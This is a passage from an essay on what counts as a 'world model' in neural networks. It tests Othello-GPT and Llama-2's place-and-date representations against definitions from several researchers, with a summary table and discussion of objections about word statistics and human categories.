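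Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train systems to act for rewards, usually mean something else by "world model". Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a large network to learn a compressed representation of a game environment in space and time, then trained a small controller to choose actions using that representation. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) likewise defines world models by how the world changes and how actions affect it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes models for interpreting the present from models for predicting the future, and puts understanding first for physical systems. To have a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense, a network must compute the next state from the current state and an action. Othello-GPT represents which discs the last move flipped, so it encodes part of a transition,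 but nobody has shown that it applies a move to a stored board.

### Having a map and making one

A system whose model meets all these conditions may still lack other abilities that people associate with having a world model. Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can answer every question about the map, including new ones. Each then receives reports on which of the fifteen possible connections exist in a new environment. One system records them as a new map and the other keeps the old one, a difference that no test on the original map could have revealed.

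Wu therefore separates five achievements that the label "world model" tends to merge: tracking something, applying an acquired structure, acquiring a structure from a full description, acquiring one from observations, and retaining it for later. On this account, the edits support the claim that Othello-GPT applies an acquired structure, the board, when it predicts moves. They are also consistent with its training, which shows that training on games can produce such a structure. It doesn't follow that the finished network, with its weights fixed, could infer the rules of another game from examples.

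Gupta and Pruthi (2025) use three cases in *Beyond World Models* to argue that tracking states and the rules for changing them would not amount to understanding. The first is Douglas Hofstadter's imagined computer built of dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. If the input is 641, a particular domino never falls. Someone tracking every domino could explain this by pointing out that its neighbours never fell, but the real explanation is that 641 is prime. The second is mathematical proof, where checking that each step is valid is different from seeing why the steps come in that order. Many mathematicians can verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof about primes that are sums of two squares but still struggle to understand it. The third is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Someone could picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain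 why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

One reply is that the states could include "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states may contain anything, no failure could count against the theory, and the understanding would come from the chosen states rather than from the model. This worry is fair for a purely verbal theory but weaker when researchers look inside a network, because they can test whether its activations encode primality and whether editing that feature changes the output, and either test could come out negative. Gupta and Pruthi's argument does limit what Othello can show. A network could track every disc without representing why corners are valuable, which is that a disc in a corner can never flip. Gupta and Pruthi argue only that having a world model doesn't settle whether an AI system understands, and they don't claim that AI systems can't.

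### The findings against each standard

The Othello column in the table refers to the network trained on random games, and the last column mainly to Llama-2.

| Standard | Requirement | Othello board | Places and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg | A simple probe can read it | Met | Met, coarsely |
| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg | Learned: the input doesn't already give it | Met for who owns each disc | Met against the name alone; mostly not met against word statistics |
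| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg | Emergent: the output doesn't give it | Met | Untested |
| Millière and Buckner | The network uses it | Met | Untested for a map as opposed to country labels |
| Millière and Buckner | It can be wrong, with matching errors in the output | Met in edited networks | Untested |
| Mitchell | Compressed and easy for the network to use | Not met for flips, on present evidence | Not met in preliminary tests |
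| Marcus | Persistent and updatable | Not met | Untested |
| Ha and Schmidhuber | Gives the next state from a state and an action | Untested | Untested |
| Wu | The system can build a new one from observations | Untested | Untested |
| Gupta and Pruthi | The system grasps what explains the states | Untested | Untested |

The entry on ease of use for places is based on the trouble Gurnee and Tegmark's models had with basic questions about space and time. The entry on use is based on the edits to cities, whose results could be explained by either a map or a set of country labels.

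### Whether word statistics disqualify a map

Sceptics argue that finding the map in a network is no achievement if it is already in the word counts. Marcus made an early version of this objection in *Muddles about models*, and the "learned" condition makes it precise. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simply compressing word counts does nearly as well on word analogies as GloVe vectors. They conclude that more work would be needed to call Gurnee and Tegmark's maps learned.

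But their condition compares the activations with the network's input, and Llama-2's input is the name of a place, not a table of word counts. Garg found that the letters of the name predict a place's position much less well than the activations do, so most of the extra information must come from the weights, and Llama-2 meets the condition as written. That shows the network has stored some geography. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg seem to have the training text in mind instead, which would test whether storing the geography took more than compressing word counts. Static vectors trained on text reach most of Llama-2's score.

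Even if it took no more than that, the map could still be a real one. Any model that a network learns from data is in some sense derivable from the data, and the Othello board follows completely from the list of moves. The board is hard to compute because of the flips, though, while compressing a table is easy. A map could also be real despite being second-hand. Wu argues that where a system got a representation doesn't determine what it can do with it, and someone who learned where Caracas is from an atlas can still use that knowledge to plan a journey.

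The best sceptical reply is that a model of the text will be wrong wherever the text is a poor guide to the world. Examples include the spellings Australia shares with Britain and the kinks in the timeline at the world wars. A network that represents places, and not just how people write about them, should be able to correct for this. Barenholtz's proposed test, which uses text that contradicts the usual associations, would show whether it does. For example, a text might put an invented town with a German name on the coast of Chile. If the decoded position moved to Chile and the model's answers about neighbouring countries changed to match, the sceptic's explanation would be much harder to defend.

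A successful probe is weaker evidence of a map when the probed information can be derived from the input, but that doesn't show that the network lacks a map. Evidence that the network uses the information would matter more than where the information came from.

### Whether a model must use human categories

The original Othello probes tested for "black" and "white", but the network turned out to use "mine" and "theirs". The absence of these labels from rule books is a weak reason to deny that the network represents the board. Given whose turn it is, either set of labels determines the other, so no information is missing, and the placement rule is simpler when stated for the player to move. The labels are also easy for people to follow, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test requires.

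A more serious problem is that researchers can only find categories they think to look for. Gupta and Pruthi point out that researchers usually choose states that seem natural to people, such as the squares of a board rather than the grain of its wood. A language model might organise places by language, trade or climate. A probe for latitude and longitude would then recover a distorted map, even if the model's representation was accurate in its own terms. But if any category is allowed, researchers could define the state as whatever the activations happen to contain, and asking whether a model has a world model would become meaningless. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require interpretability to people, but concede that this requirement is vague.

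A better restriction is to ask what the categories make easier. "Mine" and "theirs" simplify the search for legal moves, which is the network's task, but they don't simplify keeping a board up to date. After every move, all the discs swap labels, in addition to any flips. A system that carried one board forward would have to make this swap each turn, whereas Othello-GPT doesn't have to because it computes the board afresh. The swap would take little computation, so this is only a hint, but it fits the evidence from the edits that the network doesn't store a board and update it.
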